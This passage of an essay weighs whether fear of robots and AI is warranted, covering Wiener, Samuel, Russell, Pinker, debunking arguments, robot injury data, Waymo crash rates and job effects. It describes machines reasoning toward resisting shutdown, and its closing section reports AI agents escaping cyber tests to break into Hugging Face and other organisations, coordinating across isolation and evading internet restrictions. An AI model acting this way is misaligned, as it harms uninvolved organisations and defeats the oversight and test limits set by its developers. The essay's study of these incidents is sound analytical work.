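Wiener's example was awkward for Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the best-known checkers program that learned from its games. Samuel published a refutation in *Science* in September of the same year. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he writes that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argues that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from these by following the programmer's rules. Samuel says that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

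Samuel may well be right that checkers programs have no will, but Wiener's argument doesn't depend on their having one. The bottle factory bankrupts its owner without rebelling, by ordering more glass, which in Samuel's terms is a subsidiary intention derived from its instructions. Samuel's reply works only if programmers want everything that follows from their instructions, or could at least have foreseen it in time.

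The phrase "put in" hides this assumption. Samuel put every move into his checkers program in the sense that the moves resulted from rules he wrote, but not in the sense that he knew what they would be. A player who knew all of them in advance would not have lost. Likewise, someone who writes down the axioms of geometry has in a sense put in all the theorems, but can still be surprised by one.

Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described AI as "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and he didn't change his mind. Almost twenty years later, in draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later view an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and his fears "largely unjustified". But he also admitted that computers had advanced far beyond what Wiener had expected in 1952, and that this would have alarmed Wiener even more.

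Samuel had a fair point that by 1981 computers had done a great deal of good and had not caused the kind of catastrophe Wiener described. He added that Wiener, like most people in the early 1950s, had underestimated how hard it is to connect a computer to the physical world, which was one reason fully automatic factories arrived so late. This is some evidence against Wiener as a forecaster, but weaker evidence against his argument, which is about abilities that the machines of 1981 mostly lacked.

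Samuel and Wiener also disagreed less than they seemed to. Samuel complained that people who followed Wiener were "flaying the computer for man's failings", but Wiener also blamed people, at least partly. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he said that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness" in people who don't think about what machines can and cannot do. Even if the owner is at fault for giving a machine the wrong purpose, the machine is no less dangerous.

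Samuel's reply is even weaker when applied to today's learning systems. He chose the factors his program could consider and how it adjusted their weights, so a person could at least read the list of factors. Engineers who build a modern neural network choose the data, the training method and a measure of success. Training then sets millions or billions of numbers that no one wrote and that researchers can only partly interpret. The network's behaviour still results from what people did, but the network no longer follows rules "specified by the programmer" in any useful sense, and it may have learned to pursue something slightly different from what its designers rewarded.

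### Russell's modern version

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a modern form of Wiener's argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Engineers usually build AI by giving a machine a fixed objective and making it as good as possible at achieving it. Russell thinks this method becomes more dangerous as machines improve. People care about many things and will probably omit some of them from the objective. Nothing in the objective then leads the machine to protect those things, and it may push them to extremes if doing so helps even slightly.

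A mistake in a robot's objective may do little harm until the robot becomes better at pursuing that objective. Suppose a warehouse robot moving at speed *s* earns its owner 100*s* a day, but the danger to workers costs 10*s*². The robot's true daily value is 100*s* − 10*s*², which peaks at 250 when *s* is 5. The owner forgets about the danger and tells the robot to maximise 100*s*, so it always goes as fast as it can. If its top speed is 6, it is worth 240, and the owner may never notice his mistake. If he then buys a better motor that doubles the top speed to 12, the value falls to −240.

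Russell adds that a capable machine with a fixed objective may have a reason to avoid being switched off, even without a survival instinct. A robot that has to fetch coffee, for example, must stay on to do so. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore let people correct them.

He and his colleagues have analysed this idea mathematically. For example, a robot might calculate that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 2 (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), and if it switches itself off, the value is 0. But if it waits and lets the owner decide, and she knows which case is true, she will stop only the bad plan, and the expected value is 6 (0.6 × 10). So the robot does best by leaving her in control. If it calculated a 100% chance that the plan was good, waiting would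 not raise the expected value. The result also depends on the owner judging correctly and in time, which is what Wiener doubted.

A good objection is that modern AI takes instructions much less literally than a monkey's paw. If you ask a chatbot how to run a bottle factory, it will probably tell you not to make more bottles than you can sell, even if you never mentioned sales. Systems trained on a lot of human writing learn many of the limits people leave unstated, and engineers can test these systems and correct mistakes before anyone gets hurt.

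This objection weakens the argument, because it makes the crudest kinds of misunderstanding less likely. But a system can know what people want without reliably acting on it. If engineers train a system on whether people approve of its answers, it may learn to give pleasing answers instead of true ones. Testing also has limits, since a machine may behave well in every situation the engineers thought of and badly in one they didn't. Wiener and Russell give a reason to expect a certain kind of failure, but we can't work out from their argument alone how likely a disaster is. We have to learn from experience, including the recent incidents involving AI agents, how often such failures happen and how much damage they do.

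### Whose fear the argument supports

People who tell pollsters they are afraid of robots are probably thinking of jobs, privacy or a film, and hardly any are likely to mean badly specified objectives. This doesn't count against Wiener or Russell, because whether their argument is sound depends on how machines work and how well people control them, not on how people feel about robots.

For the same reason, the argument can't justify every fear of advanced AI. If Russell is right, a person who is afraid of it only because she has seen a film about killer robots has, like Owen, a fear that is fitting but not warranted. She can get some evidence for concern without following the mathematics, by learning that a number of serious computer scientists worry about losing control of such machines. If she also learns that others disagree, she has a reason not to be too confident.

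## Whether explaining a fear discredits it

A good psychological explanation can make a fear look foolish. People would probably be wary of robots even if no robot could hurt them, and some writers conclude from this that there is nothing to worry about. In numbered steps, the argument is:

1. People fear new machines whether or not the machines are dangerous.
2. So people's fear of robots is no evidence that robots are dangerous.
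3. So there is no reason for concern about robots.

Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety* (2017) comes close to dismissing a fear by explaining it. It opens with warnings about AI from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, and attributes such warnings to "a form of cognitive bias owed to our evolved psychology". It also claims that there is little cause for alarm at the moment. That may have been true in 2017, but the bias isn't evidence for it, because Hawking could have been biased and still right.

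Step 2 follows from step 1, but step 3 follows from step 2 only if there is no other evidence of danger. In the warehouse, Owen would have been afraid of either robot arm, so his fear is not evidence of which sensor is faulty. But Ruth has a maintenance report, and a manager who decided that the north hall was safe because Owen's fear comes from films would be ignoring it.

### The genetic fallacy and debunking arguments

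The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that a daydream about a snake biting its own tail gave him the idea that benzene molecules are rings. A daydream is not reliable evidence about chemistry, but the idea held up when other chemists tested it.

Sometimes, though, the origin of a belief does matter. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. If you discover that somebody slipped you this pill, and you have no other source for the belief, you should stop being confident about it because you have no good reason to hold it, even though it is true.

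The philosopher Guy Kahane analyses debunking arguments as having two premises. The first is that a certain process explains why somebody has a belief, and the second is that this process is "off-track", meaning that it doesn't track the truth. Together they are meant to show that the belief is unjustified. The second premise separates a respectable debunking argument from the genetic fallacy. Ruth's fear also has a cause, but that cause isn't off-track, so this kind of argument doesn't discredit her fear.

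Much of this literature is about morality. Sharon Street, for example, argues that natural selection shaped our moral attitudes to help our ancestors survive and reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they matched moral facts that exist independently of us. Her argument is hard to answer by checking our attitudes against those facts, because any check would seem to rely on the same attitudes. It is easier to check whether our fear of a robot arm is misplaced, because we can test how dangerous the arm is.

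John Pollock distinguished two ways of losing a reason for a belief. Suppose a wall looks red to you. If a painter you trust tells you it is white, you have a reason to think it is not red. If you learn only that a red lamp is shining on it, you lose your reason to think it is red but gain no reason to think it is another colour. Similarly, a successful explanation of the fear of robots removes the fear as a reason to think robots are dangerous, but gives no reason to think they are safe.

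### The argument in numbers

If 100 of 1,000 new technologies are seriously dangerous, each has a 10% probability of being dangerous before we know how people react to it. If we then learn that people fear it, the new probability depends on how often people fear dangerous technologies and how often they fear safe ones.

| Afraid if dangerous | Afraid if safe | Dangerous and feared | Safe and feared | Chance that a feared technology is dangerous |
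|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 810 | 10% |
| 90% | 60% | 90 | 540 | about 14% |
| 60% | 90% | 60 | 810 | about 7% |

The first row shows the debunker's case, in which people are afraid 90% of the time whether or not the technology is dangerous, so their fear leaves the probability of danger at 10%. In the second row, people often fear safe technologies but fear dangerous ones more often, so their fear is weak evidence of danger and raises the probability to about 14% (90 ÷ 630).

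Fear counts as evidence of safety only in the third row, where people fear safe technologies more often than dangerous ones. That could happen if, for instance, people panicked about eerie machines and ignored slow poisons. But the claim that people fear safe technologies more often is much stronger than the claim that they fear anything new, and the usual psychological explanations don't support it.

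Suppose that engineers have a test that 80% of dangerous technologies fail, along with 10% of safe ones. Even if the debunker is right about fear, a feared technology that fails the test has a 47% chance of being dangerous (72 of the 90 dangerous and feared technologies fail, and 81 of the 810 safe and feared ones). Without the test or any other evidence, the probability is still 10%, and most people would want to look into a 10% chance of serious danger. So to reach step 3, the debunker needs to show both that there is no other evidence and that the danger was unlikely to begin with.

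People who answer surveys have seen the same films and news reports, so each frightened person should not be counted as a separate piece of evidence. If the percentages in the second row described people who judged independently, two frightened people would raise the probability to 20%, and ten would raise it to over 85%. Given the shared sources, knowing that about half of American adults fear some effect of AI may be little better as evidence than knowing that a few of them do.

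### The argument from history

Another version of the argument is that people have always feared new technology and been wrong, so they are probably wrong about robots too. The blogger algon33 writes in *The Doomers Were Right* that the computer scientist Yann LeCun has compared fears of AI doom to fears about coffee.

The cases in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (Juma, 2016), a history of 600 years of resistance to new technology, include coffee, tractors, margarine and refrigerators. TWAS's *Innovation and its enemies* recounts that mechanical refrigeration alarmed the ice industry when it arrived in the mid-nineteenth century, and that people argued about whether refrigerated food was safe. In the United States, opponents of margarine tried to block it with laws on its taxation, labelling and sale. *Here's why we often hate new stuff* (Overly) comments that opposition to things like farm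 machinery may seem ludicrous in hindsight.

Juma thinks these people feared more than novelty. In an interview with Spooner, *When people become innovation's greatest threats*, he says that people "resist loss", whether of income, identity, worldview or power. Some of them were right about what they would lose, since refrigerators did ruin the ice trade and tractors did replace horses. Juma adds that resistance comes from perceptions rather than evidence, but a perception can be accurate, as the ice sellers' was. He also calls it "largely unprecedented" that machines can learn some jobs faster than employers can retrain the workers, so he would presumably not dismiss the fear of AI just by comparing it to the fear of coffee.

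Even the claims about safety are less straightforward than they appear in the argument. Refrigerated food turned out to be safe, but manufacturers later filled refrigerators with CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer. Nobody in the ice trade predicted this, so it doesn't vindicate their warnings, but it makes refrigeration an odd example of a harmless technology. One old complaint about coffee was that coffee houses bred revolutions. Scott Alexander points out on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that people did organise in coffee houses before the Glorious Revolution in England and the French Revolution.

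Alexander's main objection is that one false alarm proves almost nothing, because everybody already knew there had been at least one. If someone looks for a case that supports his view, finding one is not informative. Alexander admits that people who share his worries about AI make the same mistake. Stuart Russell, for example, likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This shows that experts can be wrong when they call something impossible, but they have also been right, as they were about perpetual motion machines.

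Warnings that people should have heeded are equally easy to list. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898. Manufacturers kept using asbestos for most of the following century, and edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports hundreds of thousands of deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer caused by inhaling asbestos. In the 1920s public health experts warned that lead in petrol would poison people, but oil companies went on selling leaded petrol for decades, and it harmed a great many children.

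### Counting the false alarms

To use history properly, Alexander says, we would have to show that needless panics are more common than failures to worry. He thinks that doing so is somewhere between something nobody has done and something impossible in principle. A study for the European Environment Agency did a small part of it. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases in which somebody had claimed that a government regulated a risk needlessly. They then compared each claim with the scientific evidence, starting with reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization. Their list divides up like this:

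| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| There was an alarm but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another one | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| The alarm was false | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

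Only four of the 88 supposed false alarms met Hansen and Tickner's definition of one. Three of these were food irradiation, a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, and the US government's decision to have farmers plant extra corn in 1971 because it expected a crop disease to return. Even though Hansen and Tickner took most of the cases from writers who were looking for needless scares, 28 of the 88 turned out to be real risks.

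The study is less helpful about how often people's fears are wrong, because it counts a case as a false alarm only if the government regulated the supposed risk and later evidence gave "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. The fear that the MMR vaccine causes autism was mistaken, but it doesn't count because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. If we counted all 11 unregulated alarms as mistaken fears, there would be 15 mistakes to 28 real risks, rather than 4 to 28. The 32 undecided cases could change the ratio a lot in either direction.

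The Scientific Alliance, in an article on Cambridge Network, objects that the definition depends on Hansen and Tickner's subjective judgement, and that calling the evidence on genetically modified crops undecided looks like activism. It weakens its case by wrongly reporting that they also called the evidence on the MMR vaccine undecided. But Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They also have a view to defend, because they conclude that governments worry too much about false alarms and too little about missed dangers.

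The swine flu case shows that a false alarm need not be irrational. In January 1976 a new strain of flu made 12 soldiers ill at a base in New Jersey and killed one of them. It was similar to the strain that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. New strains had always caused major epidemics, and two popular theories about flu cycles suggested that another was due. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people were vaccinated, some of them died from side effects, and the epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner think the decision wasn't obviously wrong, even with hindsight. Like Dilip's fear of the harmless robot arm, the government's fear was warranted but not fitting.

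### Choosing the comparison class

A reader might conclude from Juma's collection that warnings are usually wrong, and from the European Environment Agency's first report that they are always right, because their authors chose different sets of past cases to compare new ones with. Juma collected innovations that people resisted, many of which are now part of everyday life. The agency's report contained 14 case studies, all of hazards on which authorities acted too late. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none that they considered suitable.

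Predictions of disaster for all humanity are a third possible class. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) traces popular fears of a technological apocalypse to the years after the First World War, when nearly every pundit in the West worried that more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. Civilisation survived, so they were wrong, but their fear was hardly silly, because another world war began twenty years later and killed tens of millions. There is also a problem with counting failed predictions of human extinction, since nobody would be around to count one that had come true.

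Whether a past fear counts as a false alarm also depends on when we judge it. In 2019 OpenAI hesitated to release GPT-2, a program that writes text, because people might misuse it. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, the computer scientist Carlini recalls arguing at the time that this was unreasonable. He was right that GPT-2 would do no damage, but he now thinks he was right for the wrong reasons, because the program was just not capable enough to be dangerous. The people who worried about what later programs could do had a better argument than he did. A historian could count the episode as a false alarm about GPT-2 or as an early warning about its successors.

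History is still useful, because we have to get a prior probability from somewhere. Suppose one person estimates from her comparison class that 5% of feared technologies are seriously dangerous, and another, using a different class, estimates 30%. If a robot then fails the engineers' test described earlier, the first person should raise her estimate to about 30% and the second to about 77%. They still disagree, but both now have good reason to want the robot repaired. The more we know about a particular machine, the less we should rely on comparing it to coffee or asbestos.

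### Pinker's projection argument

The psychologist Steven Pinker offers a debunking explanation of the fear that intelligent machines will take over. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he writes that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". This projection is simpler than the psychoanalytic kind. People know one highly intelligent species, whose members often try to dominate each other, so they assume that an intelligent machine would do the same.

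Pinker gives a fuller argument in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and says it doesn't determine what the goal is. Humans want to defeat rivals and hoard resources because they evolved by natural selection, which is competitive. Engineers design machines, so they could build a highly intelligent one whose only goal is to help. He compares the fear of a takeover to worrying that jet planes, which fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* makes a similar argument, and speculates that if we had evolved from elephants we might be less inclined to link intelligence with dominance.

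Pinker explains why people believe in a takeover, but he doesn't commit the genetic fallacy, because he also argues that intelligence does not bring a desire for power. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a robot to rebel because clever creatures like to be in charge. His argument probably applies to many people whose idea of AI comes from films, and it makes their fear poor evidence of danger.

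The usual reply is that a machine could be dangerous without any desire for power. Readers commenting on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complain that Pinker has discussed the subject for years without addressing "instrumental convergence". This is the idea that very different goals can make the same intermediate steps useful. It goes roughly like this:

1. A machine has some goal, which may be completely harmless.
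2. For most goals, the machine will achieve more if it keeps running and has more resources.
3. A machine that is good enough at planning can work this out.
4. So unless its goal includes the right limits, it has a reason to resist being switched off and to acquire resources.

Russell's coffee-fetching robot is an example of the second step. The argument doesn't depend on how humans evolved, and it uses Pinker's own premise that intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. If so, engineers can build a brilliant machine whose only goal is to help, but making a machine more intelligent won't automatically give it that goal.

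Pinker also answers this version. In his example, a machine told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town because nobody told it to care about the people there. He thinks such stories are self-refuting because they require engineers clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. They also require a machine that is brilliant at everything except understanding what people meant. He says that choosing an action that best satisfies conflicting goals is part of intelligence.

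Pinker's point about understanding conflicts with his earlier argument that being smart is not the same as wanting something. If that argument is right, a machine could understand that its owners don't want the town flooded and still flood it. Pinker could reply that engineers will train machines to care about what people want, and perhaps they will, but then the safety comes from the training rather than the intelligence.

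His point about testing is stronger, since engineers can correct many mistakes along the way. He also quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who points out that a machine trying to improve itself would need new chips, which take factories, energy and materials from all over the world to make. This would slow a takeover and give people time to notice.

But whether engineers test machines well enough is a factual question, and the facts have changed. In 2018, Pinker wrote that he knew of no projects to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Several of the largest AI companies now say that this is their goal. His explanation of why people imagine robot conquerors may be as good as it was then, but it isn't evidence of how careful those companies are.

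### Motives for confidence

Anyone who dismisses fear of robots by explaining its causes should be willing to dismiss confidence in them the same way. A company that sells robots makes more money if customers think they are safe. Its engineers have spent years on them and would presumably rather not believe that the work was a mistake. Alexander similarly argues that if someone claims people tend to worry too much, someone else can claim they tend to ignore danger, and we then have to work out which bias applies in this case.

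Industries have sometimes encouraged this confidence deliberately. Hansen and Tickner report that some companies recruited well-known scientists and media experts to deny or cast doubt on the dangers of their products, whether or not those dangers were real. They also cite the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, who argues that assessors with a stake in a technology typically underestimate its risks. One innocent reason is that nobody can identify every hazard, and assessors usually treat the ones they haven't identified as if the risk were zero.

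The same arithmetic applies to reassurance as to fear. If a company would call its robot safe 95% of the time whether or not it was dangerous, and we thought there was a 10% probability of danger before hearing the company's assurance, we should still think so afterward. The company's motive to reassure us doesn't show that the robot is dangerous, just as Woods couldn't show that machines are safe merely by explaining robophobia. People who give warnings can have motives too. The ice sellers stood to gain if customers distrusted refrigerated food, and Pinker notes that wealthy donors fund institutes whose job is to discover new threats to humanity.

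A statement against the speaker's interests is usually better evidence than one that serves them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's robots are dangerous. If companies would publicly warn about dangerous robots 30% of the time and safe ones only 5% of the time, a warning would raise that probability to 40%. But a company may also warn people because a dangerous product sounds powerful, and investors like powerful products. If this led companies to warn about safe robots 25% of the time, a warning would raise the probability only to about 12%.

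## What harm robots and AI agents have done

Whether fear of robots is fitting depends partly on how much harm robots do, and researchers have counted some kinds of harm. Industrial robots kill very few people, and the driverless cars for which the best data exist injure fewer people than human drivers do. The evidence about jobs is mixed. In 2026, AI agents also broke into the computers of organisations unrelated to the agents' tasks.

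### Deaths and injuries at work

In 1979 a robot arm in an American car factory struck and killed a worker, then kept running for half an hour before anyone found the victim. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, describes this as the country's first robot-related death. He searched a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and found 41 more deaths over 26 years, or fewer than two a year. About 5,000 American workers die of work injuries in a typical year.

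In 32 of the 41 cases, the robot hit or crushed the worker while moving under its own power. Of the robots involved, 34 were fixed in place. At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance, often while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Layne describes an earlier investigation in which a laser-guided forklift started up again while a worker was removing debris from it. The typical victim had gone within reach of a machine that still had power, so Ruth's fear of an arm that doesn't stop for people is much closer to the real danger than anything Owen saw in a film.

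The number of deaths hardly changed, with 19 in the first 13 years and 22 in the last 13. Companies around the world installed about eight times as many industrial robots in 2017 as in 1993, so deaths per robot probably fell. But the count is probably too low. The census has no separate code for robots, and its descriptions of accidents were short until 2011, so a keyword search could easily miss a death, especially an early one.

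Injuries are more common and mostly minor. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims over 20 years, about 54 a year. In 85% of them, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than a week of work. About a fifth involved overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts, which isn't what people usually mean by a robot hurting someone.

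Claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the period, and claims for longer absences fell by 61%. This is encouraging, but Suresh and colleagues did not adjust the counts for the number of robots or the hours people spent near them. Ohio also lets financially stable employers insure themselves, so the state's records may leave out some large factories. Layne found that Ohio and Michigan had the most robot deaths, and that most robot deaths occurred at large employers.

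Suresh and colleagues cite 77 robot-related cases among the severe injuries reported to the US workplace safety regulator from 2015 to 2022. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of such reports, recommends sensors that can detect a single hand or foot, and measures to prevent finger amputations. In South Korea, which uses robots heavily, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019, nearly all in manufacturing.

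These figures leave out the injuries that robots prevent by taking over heavy or dangerous work. Suresh and colleagues cite German research in which exposure to robots reduced the physical intensity of jobs by 4% and disability by 5%. By Woods's test, which compares a machine with the person it replaces, industrial robots may well make work safer overall, although workers who reach inside them to clear jams are still at risk.

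Most of the deaths Layne studied involved traditional factory robots, which companies can fence off. Newer robots move around or share a workspace with people, and Layne expects the danger to workers to grow as they spend more time near these machines. In Ohio, three-quarters of the claims already involved robot arms in collaborative applications. The fatality figures are therefore better evidence about the dangers of traditional robots than about those of newer ones.

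### Driverless cars and human drivers

Driverless cars have the most detailed safety data of any robot the public meets, but nearly all of it is about Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. US regulators require companies to report crashes but not how many miles their cars drive, so nobody can tell from the crash reports alone whether a company with few crashes has safe cars or just drives them very little. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily.

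In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers on the same kinds of road in the same cities. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American insurers fund. Their main difficulty was that companies had to report even trivial incidents, including one where a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot, whereas people fail to report about half of all crashes to the police. So they read each company report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

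That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its cars also rarely caused the crashes they were in. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, though Waymo had driven little there.

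Teoh and colleagues released their study as a preprint, before peer review. The most recent peer-reviewed comparison comes from Waymo. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, compared crash rates over 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025, and adjusted for when and where the cars drove. The adjustment matters because robotaxis often drive late at night and in busy areas, when and where people crash more. Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, reprints a Waymo blog post in which the company says that the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* has accepted its two new studies of time and location.

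| Comparison | Who wrote it | Driverless miles | Difference in injury crashes | Difference in crashes with serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | IIHS | About 50 million | 81% lower | Not compared here |
| Scanlon and colleagues | Waymo | 127 million | 82% lower | 90% lower |
| Waymo's safety data to June 2026 | Waymo | 271 million | 82% lower | 95% lower |

The IIHS and Waymo figures for injuries are almost identical, although the two groups used different methods. The figures are not fully independent, because both rely on Waymo's own mileage data and crash reports. But an error large enough to reverse the result is implausible, because Waymo's cars would have to have driven only about a third of the miles it claims just to bring the 68% difference down to zero. Regulators can also take action against a company that fails to report crashes.

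Researchers can also compare the types of crash without knowing the mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars from all reporting companies with the mix for human drivers. Its results agree with *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), an earlier peer-reviewed study in which Waymo's biggest improvement over human drivers was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. The method can't show that driverless cars are safer, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

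Deaths are still too rare to compare on their own. Americans have slightly more than one road death per 100 million miles, which would mean about three deaths in 271 million miles, and a difference of one or two could easily be due to luck. A car can also be involved in a fatal crash without causing it. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a death in Dallas in which, according to police, another car hit the man first.

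### What the crash rates leave out

These comparisons all concern city streets, because Waymo's cars did not use freeways without a driver during the IIHS study, and Waymo excludes freeways from its human benchmarks. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company from the state's freeways and called its cars there an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the department acted because three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo says the construction zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

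The ban is consistent with the crash figures, because a car can handle city intersections very well and still be bad at recognising a closed lane. A crash rate would not reveal that problem until a car hit a construction worker. The DMV was judging how dangerous the behaviour was, and the absence of injuries may have been luck.

Three cars made the same mistake in the construction zone. Engineers can correct every car at once, but the correction doesn't always work the first time. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June after similar incidents in April and May, and that the DMV said the new incidents happened despite corrective action.

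Other problems involve people as well as software. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The company had designed a system that relied on the assistant to answer correctly, though Woods could point out that a human made the mistake.

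A growing number of crashes can also mislead people into thinking that self-driving cars are getting worse. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road, but its analysis of federal data found that the rate per mile was falling.

Waymo's record doesn't show that other companies' cars are safe. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Teoh and colleagues note that these two crashes were enough to shut down driverless car programmes. The other companies publish little or no mileage data, so a passenger who is wary of their cars has no crash rate to check. A passenger who knows Waymo's figures and still thinks a human driver would be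 safer than a Waymo on the same city street is probably mistaken.

### Jobs

Some people have lost their jobs to physical robots. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared parts of the United States that adopted different numbers of industrial robots between 1990 and 2007. They found that one more robot per 1,000 workers reduced the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points, or two people in every 1,000, and lowered wages. The effects were modest for the country as a whole but heavy in areas with a lot of manufacturing.

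Recent research is mostly about software. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used payroll records to track workers in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks, such as programming and customer service. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed workers, while older workers in the same occupations did better. In their August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, the gap for young workers had reached 19%.

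The 19% gap compares employment in two groups, so it doesn't show what share of the exposed workers lost their jobs. If both groups started at 100 and the comparison group grew to 105, a 19% gap would put the exposed group at about 85. Part of the gap may be people who were never hired into the exposed occupations and who may have found other work. It is also hard to separate AI from other causes, such as technology companies hiring too many people during the pandemic. The Stanford economists tried to do so by comparing workers within the same firms, which accounts for problems that affect a whole firm equally but not for those that affect only its junior programmers.

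Other evidence points to small effects so far. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined surveys of Danish workers with official records of their pay and hours, and found that AI chatbots had essentially no effect on either. The Danish and American results can both be right, because if employers stop hiring junior staff but keep everyone else, average earnings barely change even though new graduates have a much harder time finding jobs.

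The evidence supports fear for the jobs of particular groups better than fear of mass unemployment. A 23-year-old programmer has good reason to worry about her prospects, as the cloth finishers did when they saw the shearing frame. AI has not put much of the population out of work so far, though the evidence doesn't rule out larger losses later.

### AI agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could carry out cyberattacks, and they were supposed to stay inside the test. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and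 about 700 had joined the attack.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them, not to steal the answers. This fits Wiener's argument quite well, because the agents pursued a measure of success in a way their developers had not intended, and OpenAI established only a week after the attack that its agents were probably responsible.

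Anthropic, another large AI company, disclosed the same month that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. In September, OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run had got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot.

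These incidents compromised the security of other people's computers, but none of the reports describes a physical injury. They are less serious than a fatal factory accident but more informative about human control of AI. Pinker expected engineers to test powerful machines before relying on them, but these break-ins happened while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing theirs.

The UK AI Security Institute gave AI agents a cyber task in a simulated environment and recorded how often they attacked targets outside it. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so these percentages don't measure how often the released product would do this.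 The results suggest that a more capable model does not necessarily behave better.

### What software incidents show about robots

These agents had no bodies, so their behaviour supports a fear of artificial agents more directly than a fear of robots. The arm in Ruth's hall has no goal that would lead it to break into another company's computers. Repairing its sensor would protect Ruth, but it would not protect Hugging Face from the agents.

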